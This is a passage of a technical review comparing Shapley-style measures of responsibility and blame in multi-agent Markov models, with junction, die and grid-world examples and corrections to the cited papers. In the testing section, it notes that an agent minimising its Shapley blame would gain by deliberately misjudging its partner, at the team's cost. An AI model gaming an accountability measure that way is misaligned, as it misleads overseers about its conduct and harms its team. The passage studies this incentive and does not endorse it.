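|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles | Neither | 1 |
| First vehicle | Second vehicle | 0.6 |
| Second vehicle | First vehicle | 0.2 |
| Neither | Both vehicles | 0.12 |

With two agents, each share is the average of two marginal contributions:

$$\mathrm{Sh}(1)=\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64$$

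$$\mathrm{Sh}(2)=\tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24$$

The shares add up to 0.88, which is the avoidable part of the crash probability of 1. The first vehicle has the larger share because its brakes work better, so using them would reduce that probability more.

The same definition gives a formula for any braking probabilities. Let the vehicles brake with probabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂, so that they fail to stop with probabilities *p*₁ = 1 − 0.8*x*₁ and *p*₂ = 1 − 0.4*x*₂. The four coalition values are then *p*₁*p*₂, 0.6*p*₁, 0.2*p*₂ and 0.12, and the shares are

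$$\mathrm{Sh}(1)=\tfrac12(p_1-0.2)(p_2+0.6),\qquad \mathrm{Sh}(2)=\tfrac12(p_2-0.6)(p_1+0.2).$$

Each cell below gives the first vehicle's share and then the second's.

| | Second vehicle brakes | Second vehicle does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| **First vehicle brakes** | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.08 |
| **First vehicle does not brake** | 0.48 and 0 | 0.64 and 0.24 |

A vehicle that always brakes has a share of 0 whatever the other does. One that doesn't brake has a larger share if the other doesn't brake either. If only the first vehicle fails to brake, the probability of a crash rises by 0.48, and if only the second fails to, it rises by 0.08. If both fail to brake, it rises by 0.88, which is 0.32 more than the sum of the separate increases. The Shapley formula splits that 0.32 equally between the two vehicles.

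### Three properties of the shares

Mu and Najib prove that the shares have three properties they consider necessary for fairness. *Efficiency*, which all Shapley values have, means that the shares add up to the avoidable probability, because the agents' contributions take the total from *v*(∅) to *v*(*N*) whatever order they join in. *Symmetry* means that two agents have equal shares if they contribute equally to every coalition that contains neither of them. The *null-player property* means that an agent that adds nothing to any coalition, such as a vehicle that always brakes, has a share of 0. Mu and Najib also claim that shares are sub-additive and monotonic across outcomes, which would matter for adding up responsibility over many decisions.

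Shares are never negative, because holding one more agent to its strategy leaves the others with fewer ways to prevent the outcome. A vehicle therefore cannot offset its responsibility at one junction with a negative share at another.

The measure also gives sensible results in several cases that the earlier definitions handled badly, although Mu and Najib do not work through them. When three agents push a car off a cliff and any two would have been enough, none of them is passively responsible, but the measure gives each a share of ⅓ because a coalition has value 1 if it contains at least two of them and 0 otherwise.

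In the firing squad of ten with one live bullet, each marksman who fires adds 1/10 to the probability that the prisoner dies, and so has a share of 1/10. A marksman who refuses has a share of 0, whereas refusing does not reduce forward responsibility.

The vehicle with two braking systems now has a reason to use the better one. It is the only agent, so its share is the whole avoidable probability, which is 0 if it uses the brakes that fail with probability 0.2 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if it uses the brakes that fail with probability 0.6.

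Agents can also be responsible for good outcomes. If both vehicles brake, they pass safely with probability 0.88. Mu and Najib calculate the vehicles' responsibility for passing safely at the next step and again find shares of 0.64 and 0.24, this time as credit. The vehicles' responsibility for a crash is 0, because they can't make a crash any less likely.

### Using a share as a limit

Mu and Najib's measure works better before an outcome than after it, although they call it retrospective. Suppose the first vehicle brakes with probability 0.9 and the second always brakes. If the first vehicle happens not to brake and they crash, its share is 0.048, the same as if it had braked and slid. An investigator would want to distinguish these two cases, but a planner choosing the braking probability doesn't need to, because neither has happened yet.

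The shares depend on the whole strategy profile, so the planner needs to know what the other vehicle will do. If it does not know, it can allow for the worst case. The first vehicle's share is at most 0.64(1 − *x*₁), so braking with probability 0.844 or higher guarantees it a share of no more than 0.1. The second vehicle can guarantee the same by braking with probability 0.583 or higher. If both brake with exactly these probabilities, they crash with probability 0.25.

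Because the shares add up to the avoidable probability (efficiency), a cap on every agent's share also limits the probability of a crash. If no share exceeds *d*, that probability is at most 0.12 + 2*d*, or 0.32 when *d* is 0.1. Capping the ratios gave no such limit because their sum was not the probability of any event. Mu and Oren, whose measures of responsibility also compare sets of histories, leave the link between those measures and Shapley values for later work.

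The cap limits harm only if both vehicles obey it. If the second vehicle always brakes and the first never does, the second has a share of 0 and the crash probability is 0.6. But a lower cap always requires each vehicle to brake more, whereas under the passive ratio a low cap could exclude the careful strategy and allow the reckless one.

The right action is less obvious when agents have to coordinate. Suppose two players want their pennies to match, so the bad outcome is a mismatch. Each has a share of ½ if one picks heads and the other tails, and a share of 0 if both pick heads. A player who picks heads therefore can't work out her share without predicting her partner's choice.

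Tossing the coin is no safer. If player 1 tosses her coin and player 2 picks heads, they mismatch with probability ½. Player 1 could have avoided this by picking heads, so her share is ½. Player 2's share is 0 because no choice of hers would have lowered the probability of a mismatch against a tossed coin.

### The logic PATL-SR

Mu and Najib include the measure in a logic called PATL-SR, which also has formulas about probabilities and rewards. For example,

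$$\langle\{1,2\}\rangle D_{\le 0}[\mathrm{bCR}_1(\sigma,\Diamond_{\le 2}\,\text{crash})]$$

states that the first vehicle's degree of responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0 under the strategy profile σ. Here bCR stands for backward counterfactual responsibility. The formula is true if both vehicles brake. As in PATL+R, the responsibility operator evaluates given strategies and does not search for strategies that would meet the limit.

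The coalition in angle brackets determines whose strategies count. Only its members receive shares, and agents outside it are treated as always doing their best to prevent the outcome. If the coalition contains only the first vehicle, its degree is *v*({1}) − *v*(∅), which is 0.48(1 − *x*₁). The vehicle can compute this without forecasting what the second vehicle will do, so this version suits a planner who has no information about the others, though its assumption about them is optimistic. If neither vehicle brakes, the two one-member degrees are 0.48 and 0.08, which leaves 0.32 of the avoidable probability unassigned.

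These figures use the ordinary Shapley formula for the members of the coalition, which seems to be what Mu and Najib intend. Their printed definition subtracts *v*({*i*}) instead of *v*(*J*), the value of the coalition that agent *i* joins. Their algorithm subtracts the right term, but its weights depend on the number of agents in the whole game instead of the number in the coalition. The definition and the algorithm also both omit a factorial from the weights. For the first vehicle alone, the definition would always give 0, and the algorithm would give half the correct degree. Even with both vehicles in the coalition, the algorithm would give the first a degree of 0.24 instead of 0.64 when neither brakes.

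To compute an agent's share, the algorithm takes each coalition in turn and solves the MDP that remains once the coalition's strategies are fixed, first without the agent in the coalition and then with it. It multiplies the difference between the two results by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Solving each MDP takes polynomial time, and the algorithm can discard each result once it has updated the total. Mu and Najib conclude that checking a PATL-SR formula is in PSPACE, the same bound as for rPATL, the logic with probabilities and rewards that they extend.

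The calculation uses little memory but can still be slow, because ten agents have 1,024 coalitions, each with its own MDP. A longer time limit adds only a modest amount of computation, because an MDP can be solved by working backwards one step at a time. But the algorithms for PATL+R had to go through every history.

Working backwards finds the best action at each step, which may depend on how much time remains, but Mu and Najib's definition allows only memoryless strategies. In an invented example, a vehicle is parked on a slope above a wall. Each minute, its driver can either hold the brake, which fails and causes a crash with probability 0.1, or release it, which causes a crash in the following minute. The outcome in question is a crash within two minutes.

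If the driver holds the brake throughout, the probability of a crash by the deadline is 0.19, and no memoryless strategy does better. But if she holds it for one minute and then releases it, the probability is only 0.1, because the vehicle then hits the wall in the third minute, after the deadline. The definition assigns a share of 0 to a driver who holds throughout, while the algorithm with corrected weights assigns her 0.09 for failing to postpone the crash until after the deadline. The definition's answer is more reasonable here, but only because its restriction to memoryless strategies happens to exclude holding the brake and then releasing it.

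### A price on responsibility

An agent may care about its reward as well as its responsibility. Mu and Najib define its utility as

$$u_i(\sigma)=\text{expected reward}-\lambda\cdot\mathrm{Sh}(i),$$

where λ is the price of responsibility. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, which they interpret both as a prediction of how such agents would choose and as advice on how they should.

In the example, the first vehicle earns 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, while the second earns 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. A crash reduces the first vehicle's payoff by 3 and the second's by 1. With λ set to 10, we can calculate all four pairs of utilities from these payoffs and the shares above. Each cell lists the first vehicle's utility, then the second's.

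| | Second vehicle brakes | Second vehicle does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| **First vehicle brakes** | 2.64 and 0.88 | 2.40 and 2.00 |
| **First vehicle does not brake** | −4.60 and 0.40 | −7.40 and −0.40 |

The first vehicle does better by braking, whatever the second does. If the first brakes, the second does better by not braking. These actions form the only equilibrium, because each vehicle acts once and its utility is linear in its braking probability. The vehicles then crash with probability 0.2, of which 0.08 was avoidable, and the second vehicle's share is the full 0.08.

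When the first vehicle brakes, the second would brake only if λ were above 24. By braking, the second vehicle gives up 2 and lowers the probability of a crash by 0.08, so braking is worthwhile only if it counts a crash as a loss of more than 2/0.08 = 25. Its own payoff accounts for 1 of this loss, and λ has to supply the other 24.

As with PATL+R, a designer can also require the equilibrium to satisfy a given formula. For example, if the probability of a crash must be at most 0.15, no equilibrium meets the condition at λ = 10, so the designer must raise λ or change the rewards. The model does not determine what λ should be.

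A penalty on shares can be too weak when other agents are careless. If the first vehicle does not brake, the second lowers the probability of a crash by 0.4 when it brakes, but its own share falls by only 0.24. The other 0.16 comes off the first vehicle's share. The second vehicle therefore brakes only if λ is above about 6.7. If each vehicle's penalty were instead λ times the whole avoidable probability, the second would brake at any λ above 4.

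Penalizing everyone for the whole avoidable probability also has a drawback. Suppose the two agents who should each lift a table both do nothing, so the task certainly fails. If one starts to lift alone, the task still fails, so under this penalty neither has a reason to go first. Shares give them a reason. While both do nothing, each has a share of ½. An agent that lifts alone reduces its share to 0 and raises its partner's to 1. If λ/2 is greater than the effort of lifting, each agent prefers to lift whatever the other does, and the task succeeds. Parker and colleagues' clean plans give the same result, but a penalty also works when agents weigh responsibility against other things.

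### The equilibrium printed in the paper

Mu and Najib report a different equilibrium for the junction, in which the first vehicle brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625. These probabilities solve Mu and Najib's printed equations, but the utilities behind those equations contain errors.

The printed shares for this example are 0 for the first vehicle and 0.2*x*₁ − 0.32*x*₁*x*₂ for the second. If neither vehicle brakes, both shares are 0, although the same paper gives 0.64 and 0.24 elsewhere. If both brake, the second vehicle's share is −0.12, but a share cannot be negative. The paper's other examples use the same crash probabilities (0.12, 0.2, 0.6 and 1), so those are not in doubt.

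The printed rewards have a separate problem. The second vehicle's expected reward is

$$2-1.6x_1-2x_2+1.6x_1x_2,$$

which is what we get by counting payoffs only in histories that end in a crash. A vehicle that gets through safely then earns nothing, while the second vehicle makes a profit of 2 by crashing without braking. Mu and Najib's definition of utility adds up payoffs over all histories, but their reward operator and their instructions for computing utility include only histories that satisfy the outcome formula. The first vehicle's printed reward follows the same rule, except that the coefficient of *x*₁*x*₂ should be −0.4 and they have −1.6. This slip matters. With the correct coefficient, the first vehicle's expected reward always rises as it brakes more often, so it has no reason to randomise.

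If we correct the shares and keep λ at 10, the result depends on which histories count.

| | First vehicle brakes | Second vehicle brakes | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.42 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Payoffs counted in every history | Always | Never | 0.20 |
| Payoffs counted only after a crash | Always | Always | 0.12 |

The second row is the sensible reading, because drivers care about getting through. In the third row, the second vehicle brakes at any λ above 5, but only because crossing safely without braking no longer gives it any payoff. Neither reading has an equilibrium in which the vehicles randomise. The printed strategies would cause a crash half the time, so following them would make the junction much more dangerous than the payoffs and the responsibility penalty imply.

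### When equal utilities are not an equilibrium

The general method for finding equilibria also has a gap. Like the method for PATL+R, it uses equations stating that an agent who randomises gets the same utility from every action it uses, but these equations identify equilibria only if utility has a suitable shape. Mu and Najib require utility to be *quasi-concave*, which for a single probability means that utility never falls and then rises as the probability increases.

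They claim that this holds whenever the outcome is reaching or avoiding some state. They argue that an agent can achieve the best result with a memoryless, deterministic strategy, so the probability of the outcome must be linear in the agent's action probabilities. This doesn't follow, because knowing that one optimal strategy is deterministic doesn't tell us how the probability of the outcome changes as the agent varies its action probabilities.

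The claim already fails in matching pennies. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin and player 1 picks heads with probability *q*. The players mismatch half the time whatever *q* is. To find *v*({1}), however, we let player 2 respond as well as possible to *q*. She picks heads if *q* is above ½ and tails if it is below, so the lowest probability of a mismatch is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Player 1's share works out at half of that:

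$$\mathrm{Sh}(1)=\tfrac12\min(q,\,1-q)$$

A player's share is 0 if she always picks the same side and ¼ if she tosses a fair coin. If the players care only about responsibility, tossing two fair coins is not an equilibrium, because either player could reduce her share from ¼ to 0 by always picking the same side. It still satisfies the equilibrium equations, because heads and tails give each player the same utility.

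Linearity fails for a second reason if an agent can return to the same state. Suppose a van passes a school twice, and the outcome is that it speeds past at least once. A memoryless strategy gives one probability *x* of speeding for as long as the van has not yet sped, so it must use the same *x* on the second pass as on the first. The probability of the outcome is

$$1-(1-x)^2=2x-x^2,$$

which is not linear in *x*. The van is the only agent and could avoid the outcome entirely, so this is also its share.

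Suppose the van earns 1 for each pass at speed, and λ is 2. Once the van has sped, the outcome has already happened and speeding again adds no responsibility, so it speeds on the second pass too.

| Probability of speeding, *x* | Expected reward | Share | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Always speeding and never speeding give the same utility, so the equations allow the van to mix them, but every mixture is worse than either. Neither problem arises at the junction, because each vehicle acts only once and braking is its best way to prevent a crash whatever the other vehicle does.

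Mu and Najib's proof that an equilibrium can be computed in PSPACE depends on the same equations, so it applies only to games where the linearity condition holds. A program could detect the false equilibria by checking directly whether any agent can improve its utility by changing its strategy. For a van that passes the school *k* times, the probability of the outcome is 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵏ, so this check involves a polynomial whose degree grows with the length of the run.

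## Dividing a change in long-run value among parameters or policies

Two vehicles that meet at the icy junction every morning will almost certainly crash eventually. Their owners might therefore care less about the probability of a crash than about an expected total, such as the number of crossings before the first crash or the sum of future rewards.

In *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian Models*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) divide the change in a long-run value when the parameters of a Markov chain move from one setting to another. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) divide the gap between what a group's policies achieve and the best the group could have achieved.

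### Moving from one setting to another

Baier and colleagues work with parametric Markov chains and assume that an independent agent controls each parameter, so a parameter's share of responsibility is also an agent's share. Mu and colleagues later used parametric Markov chains to encode strategies.

Let *f* be the value of interest, *a* the old setting of the parameters and *b* the new one. An *attribution scheme* gives each parameter *i* a share of the change *f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*), and it must satisfy six axioms:

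1. *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole change.
2. *Dummy*: a parameter that has no effect on *f* gets 0.
3. *Symmetry*: renaming the parameters does not change their shares.
4. *Linearity*: if *f* is a weighted sum of two functions, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares for those functions.
5. *Non-negativity*: if raising a parameter never lowers *f*, and the parameter did not fall, its share is not negative.
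6. *Affine scale invariance*: measuring a parameter in different units, or from a different zero point, does not change any share.

The expected total reward over a fixed number of steps is the sum of the expected rewards at each step, so by linearity a parameter's share of the total is the sum of its shares at each step.

If *f* is itself linear, the division is easy, because each parameter's share is its slope multiplied by the distance it moved. In most chains the slope changes as the parameters move. Baier and colleagues therefore follow a path from the old setting to the new one and add up each parameter's effect along the way. The *Aumann–Shapley* scheme uses a straight line, so all the parameters move together:

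$$\mathrm{AS}_i=(b_i-a_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(a+t(b-a)\bigr)\,dt$$

The *Shapley–Shubik* scheme changes one parameter at a time and averages each parameter's effect over every possible order. This is the ordinary Shapley value, with *g*(*C*) equal to *f* when the parameters in *C* have their new values and the others their old ones.

Baier and colleagues recommend choosing paths that match how the system could actually change. Some parameters cannot change together, and others cannot change fully in a single step. They also state that every path scheme satisfies all six axioms, but a single asymmetric path violates symmetry. Suppose *f* = *xy* and both parameters move from 0 to 1. If *x* moves first, it has no effect because *y* is still 0, so *y* is credited with the whole change, even though the two parameters play identical roles. The straight line and the average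 over all orders avoid this problem.

### A loaded die

Baier and colleagues illustrate the schemes with a method for simulating a die by tossing coins. Three coins land heads with probabilities *x*, *y* and *z*. The die shows 1 if the first coin lands heads, the second heads and the third tails. If the third lands heads instead, the process goes back to the second coin. The probability of a 1 is therefore

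$$\frac{xy(1-z)}{1-yz}.$$

With three fair coins this is 1/6. Now suppose someone bends two of the coins so that *x* rises from ½ to ¾ and *y* falls from ½ to ¼, while *z* stays at ½. The formula simplifies to *xy*/(2 − *y*), and the probability of a 1 falls to 3/28. The change to divide is 3/28 − 1/6 = −5/84, or about −0.0595.

On the straight line, *x* = (2 + *t*)/4 and *y* = (2 − *t*)/4. The slope with respect to *x* is *y*/(2 − *y*), which equals (2 − *t*)/(6 + *t*) on this line. The slope with respect to *y* is 2*x*/(2 − *y*)², which equals 8(2 + *t*)/(6 + *t*)². The shares are then

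$$\mathrm{AS}_x=\tfrac14\int_0^1\frac{2-t}{6+t}\,dt=2\ln\tfrac76-\tfrac14\approx 0.0583$$

$$\mathrm{AS}_y=-\tfrac14\int_0^1\frac{8(2+t)}{(6+t)^2}\,dt=\tfrac{4}{21}-2\ln\tfrac76\approx -0.1178$$

The logarithms cancel when we add the shares, which leaves exactly −5/84. The third coin did not change, so its share is 0.

The Shapley–Shubik scheme needs only the values at the corners. Bending the first coin alone would raise the probability of a 1 to 1/4, and bending the second alone would lower it to 1/14. The shares are

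$$\mathrm{ShS}_x=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14-\tfrac16\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac3{28}-\tfrac1{14}\right)=\tfrac5{84}\approx 0.0595$$

$$\mathrm{ShS}_y=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1{14}-\tfrac16\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac3{28}-\tfrac14\right)=-\tfrac5{42}\approx -0.1190$$

Both schemes give the two coins shares of opposite sign, with the second coin's share about twice as large in magnitude. Unlike Mu and Najib's shares, these can be negative, so an agent that controls several parameters could offset a harmful change in one with a helpful change in another.

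### Vehicles that meet every day

We can apply the same schemes to the icy junction, although Baier and colleagues do not. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that vehicles 1 and 2 fail to stop. If both vehicles switch from braking to not braking, *p*₁ rises from 0.2 to 1 and *p*₂ from 0.6 to 1. For a single crossing, the value is the crash probability *p*₁*p*₂, and both schemes give the vehicles shares of 0.64 and 0.24 respectively. Mu and Najib's measure gives the same shares, because braking is the best alternative for each vehicle.

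Now suppose the vehicles meet every day until they crash. The expected number of crossings, including the last, is 1/(*p*₁*p*₂), which is 8.33 if both brake and 1 if neither does. The schemes divide this loss of 7.33 crossings differently.

| | First vehicle | Second vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | −5.33 | −2.00 |
| Aumann–Shapley | −5.80 | −1.53 |

The straight line puts more weight on the first vehicle because most of the loss comes early, while the first vehicle's brakes are still deteriorating quickly in relative terms. The first vehicle accounts for six-sevenths of the rate of loss at the start of the line and two-thirds at the end. Changing one vehicle at a time uses only the values at the corners. Neither answer is wrong, but only one of them keeps both vehicles within a limit of 5.5 lost crossings each.

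### Deciding whether a share passes a threshold

To enforce a limit, a program must decide whether a share is at least some rational number *r*. It can compute Shapley–Shubik shares exactly, using fractions, by evaluating *f* at every corner, although *n* parameters have 2ⁿ corners. Aumann–Shapley shares usually contain logarithms, so a program can only approximate them. In the die example, the first coin's share is 0.058301…, so computing a few more digits shows that it exceeds 0.0583. But if a share were exactly equal to *r*, computing more digits would never settle whether it was at least *r*.

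Baier and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always settle the question if *f* is a *rational function*, meaning a ratio of two polynomials. Along a straight line, the slope is then also a ratio of polynomials in *t*. The algorithm factors the denominator and splits the ratio into simple fractions, as in a calculus course. Their integrals combine into an expression of the form

$$\beta_0+\beta_1\log\alpha_1+\dots+\beta_m\log\alpha_m,$$

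in which every α and β is an *algebraic number*, a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. Arctangents can also appear, but they are logarithms of complex numbers in disguise.

The last step uses Baker's theorem from number theory, which provides a computable margin such that the logarithmic part is either exactly 0 or further from 0 than the margin. The algorithm computes the logarithmic part precisely enough to tell which. If it is 0, only algebraic numbers remain, and known methods can compare them exactly. If it is not 0, the theorem implies that the share is irrational and so cannot equal *r*, and computing enough digits of the share shows which is larger.

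The algorithm must also check that every setting along the path is a valid Markov chain and that *f* is defined there. Testing whether the logarithmic part is 0 can take exponential time, and *f* can be very large. Baier and colleagues cite chains with *k* parameters and *k* + 3 states for which *f* is a polynomial with 2ᵏ terms, which is over a million when *k* = 20. They expect numerical integration to be good enough in practice but do not report an implementation.

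### Which values the result covers

The theorem applies to any property whose value is a rational function of the parameters. Baier and colleagues show that this includes the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula, as well as the mean and variance of the reward collected before the chain reaches a target state, even if later rewards are discounted. In each case the value is the solution of a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the parameters, and solving it requires only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

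They also mention long-run average reward in their abstract, but not in the lemma that lists the covered properties. The same reasoning applies to it if the set of possible transitions doesn't change, because the long-run proportion of time spent in each state is also found by solving linear equations.

That condition matters over long runs. Suppose a vehicle crosses forever and crashes with probability *x* each time. The probability that it ever crashes is 1 for every *x* above 0, but 0 for *x* = 0. No rational function takes these values, so integrating a slope can't give the change between a perfectly safe setting and a slightly unsafe one. Discounting future crashes, or counting only the first thousand crossings, removes the jump.

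### Using the method before deployment

Baier and colleagues class their method as backward-looking because it assigns responsibility after someone has observed a change in the parameters. They cite a philosophical distinction in which forward responsibility concerns a model as a whole and backward responsibility concerns a particular course of events. But a change of parameters is not a course of events, and it can occur even if neither the old chain nor the new one has run and nothing bad has happened.

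A designer can therefore use the method in advance, with the current design as the old setting and a proposed one as the new. The shares would show which parameters account for a predicted rise in failures. Baier and colleagues suggest applying the method to fault trees, which model a system's failure in terms of its components. A designer could also calculate the effect of suppliers' promised tolerances and ask for tighter ones where a component's share is large.

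To choose a repair, she should evaluate *f* for each repaired design, because a vehicle's share of the loss can differ from the gain from repairing it. If neither vehicle brakes at the junction, restoring only the first vehicle's brakes raises the expected number of crossings from 1 to 5, and restoring only the second vehicle's raises it to 1.67. The first vehicle's share of the loss is larger than the 4 crossings gained by repairing it under both schemes, because the share includes part of the loss that only repairing both vehicles would recover.

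The result also depends on the baseline setting. If the baseline is an already careless design, agents may get only small shares of responsibility for further carelessness. If it is a design nobody could have built, the agents share responsibility for harm they could not have avoided.

### Blame for falling short of the best

Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid having to choose a reference setting by comparing agents with the best they could have done. Their model is a *multi-agent Markov decision process*, a stochastic game in which all the agents share one reward. A *policy* is a memoryless strategy, which may be random. The value of a joint policy π is its expected discounted return,

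$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots\bigr],$$

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards that the agents' joint actions earn at successive steps. The discount factor γ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.99, the value used in Triantafyllou and colleagues' experiments, a loss a hundred steps from now counts for 37% as much as the same loss now, and a loss five hundred steps away for 0.7%. An agent can therefore do serious harm late in a long run and incur very little blame.

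The total blame is the shortfall Δ, the best possible return minus the return of the agents' actual policies. For any group *S*, let Δ_S be the amount by which its members could raise the return if they switched to their best policies and the other agents kept theirs. Putting *g*(*S*) = Δ_S into the Shapley formula gives each agent's blame.

For one crossing of the icy junction, let a crash have a reward of −1 and a safe passage a reward of 0. If neither vehicle brakes, the first could recover 0.8 by braking, the second 0.4 and the two together 0.88. The Shapley blame is

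$$\tfrac12(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.88-0.4)=0.64$$

for the first vehicle and 0.24 for the second. Mu and Najib's shares are the same, and this is not a coincidence. They hold a coalition to its strategies and let everyone else improve, while Triantafyllou and colleagues let the coalition improve and hold everyone else fixed. Reading each order of arrival backwards turns one calculation into the other. So for a single bad outcome, without discounting, the two measures always agree, and any weakness of one is also a weakness of the other.

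The return can also mix harms with missed opportunities. An agent that fails to earn 5 then gets the same blame as one that causes damage worth 5. To measure responsibility for harm alone, a designer has to include only harm in the reward.

### When doing better brings more blame

An agent that improves its policy while the others keep theirs should not receive more blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this property *performance monotonicity*. To prove that the Shapley value lacks it, they use a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2 once and receive the following reward.

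| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both choose 0. The shortfall is 2, and either agent could make it up alone by choosing 2, so each gets half the blame, which is 1. Now suppose agent 1 switches to 1. The reward rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve the result, so agent 1's blame rises from 1 to the full 1.1.

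The same example shows that no method can satisfy performance monotonicity if it also distributes the whole shortfall, treats equal agents equally, and does not blame an agent that contributes nothing. When both agents choose 0, a method with the first two of these properties must give each of them 1. After the switch, a method with the first and third must give agent 1 the full 1.1.

This is a problem for a cap on Mu and Najib's shares. If the rewards are converted into probabilities of harm, a reward of 0 means certain harm, 0.9 means a probability of 0.55, and 2 means no harm. When both agents choose action 0, harm is certain and each has a share of 0.5. If agent 1 chooses action 1 instead, the probability of harm is nearly halved, but agent 1's share rises to 0.55. A cap of 0.5 therefore allows agent 1 to make harm certain but forbids the safer action. Agent 1 can still meet the cap by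 choosing action 2, which removes the harm, but an agent that cannot take the best action may have to take the worst instead of the second best.

This cannot happen at the icy junction, because braking more always lowers a vehicle's share. It happens when an agent's improvement also removes another agent's power to help. An agent that partly fixes a problem, but in doing so prevents everyone else from helping, bears sole responsibility for what remains. Assigning responsibility this way has some merit as a judgement after the event, but it can mislead a planner who uses it as a guide.

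### Alternatives to the Shapley value

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with four other methods. The *Banzhaf index* also averages an agent's marginal contributions, but it gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With two agents, it equals the Shapley value. The *marginal contribution* method assigns each agent blame equal to what it could have gained alone, Δᵢ. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much total blame as possible without any group's blame exceeding what that group could have recovered.

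Their own method, *average participation*, divides each Δ_S equally among the members of *S* who are *pivotal*, meaning that they could add something to at least one group. It then averages over all the non-empty groups:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta_S}{\text{number of pivotal agents in }S}$$

if agent *i* is pivotal, and 0 otherwise. The total blame equals the average of Δ_S over all the groups, which is at most Δ. If neither vehicle brakes at the junction, the first gets (0.8 + 0.44)/3 ≈ 0.41 and the second (0.4 + 0.44)/3 = 0.28, and the remaining 0.19 of the shortfall goes to nobody.

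| Property | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame equals the shortfall | Yes | No | Weaker form | No | No |
| Total blame never exceeds the shortfall | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No group gets more blame than it could recover | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agents that contribute equally get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
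| An agent that contributes nothing gets none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Larger marginal contributions never mean less blame | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Doing better never brings more blame | No | No | Weaker form | Yes | No |

Average participation guarantees performance monotonicity only when an agent's change of policy leaves the set of pivotal agents unchanged. In the game above, the set changes because agent 2 stops being pivotal, but agent 1's blame still falls, as it should, from 1 to 0.73. If the reward of 0.9 were replaced by 0.3 throughout, however, agent 1's blame would rise from 1 to 1.13 when it improved its policy. So only the marginal contribution method always guarantees performance monotonicity, though it has other defects.

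### Testing the methods

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a grid of 64 squares, where two agents share control of one actor. Agent 1 steers towards a goal that gives a reward of 1, and some squares carry a penalty of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.5. Agent 2 can replace any of agent 1's moves with the best one, for a penalty of 0.05. It decides when to intervene using a model of how often agent 1 will steer well, and the experimenters varied the model's accuracy.

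Agent 2 did best when its model of its partner was correct. It also received the least blame then under marginal contribution and average participation, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index it received less blame when it acted on a wrong model. An agent trying to minimise its Shapley blame would therefore have had a reason to misjudge its partner on purpose, even though the team would have done worse.

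A second experiment tests the methods when agents have to coordinate. Four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 choose between an upper and a lower path at each of five steps. They earn 1 at each of the first four steps if the total weight on the lower path reaches a threshold, and lose 1 otherwise. All four always choose the upper path. Thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10 require at least one, two, three and four agents to switch to the lower path. Triantafyllou and colleagues plot the total blame for each case. We can calculate it exactly, as a fraction of the shortfall, because each group of agents can recover either the whole shortfall or none of it.

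| Agents needed | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

With four agents, marginal contribution assigns a total of four times the shortfall when any one agent could have fixed the problem, and nothing when two or more had to act together. A cap based on it would let a team fail completely as long as no single member could have prevented the failure. Average participation still assigns some blame when agents had to act together, but the amount shrinks quickly as more of them are needed. When all four are needed, each gets 1/60 of the shortfall, so a cap that looks strict would never bind.

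The Shapley value always assigns the full amount. When two agents are needed, it gives shares of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12 in descending order of weight. These are the same shares as in Bulling and Dastani's four-agent game, which has the same pattern of coalitions. A designer therefore has to choose between a measure that accounts for all the avoidable loss and one that never discourages an agent from improving.

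### When the policies are uncertain

These calculations require the agents' policies, which an observer may only be able to estimate. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty about the policies should never increase an agent's blame. They call this *Blackstone consistency*, after William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Their method achieves this by computing an agent's blame under every plausible joint policy and assigning the lowest amount.

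In simulations, applying the Shapley value to a single best estimate usually assigned an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone-consistent version never assigned an agent too much blame, but it assigned less blame overall as uncertainty rose. Among the Blackstone-consistent methods, average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality dropped to assigning no blame even when estimation errors were small.

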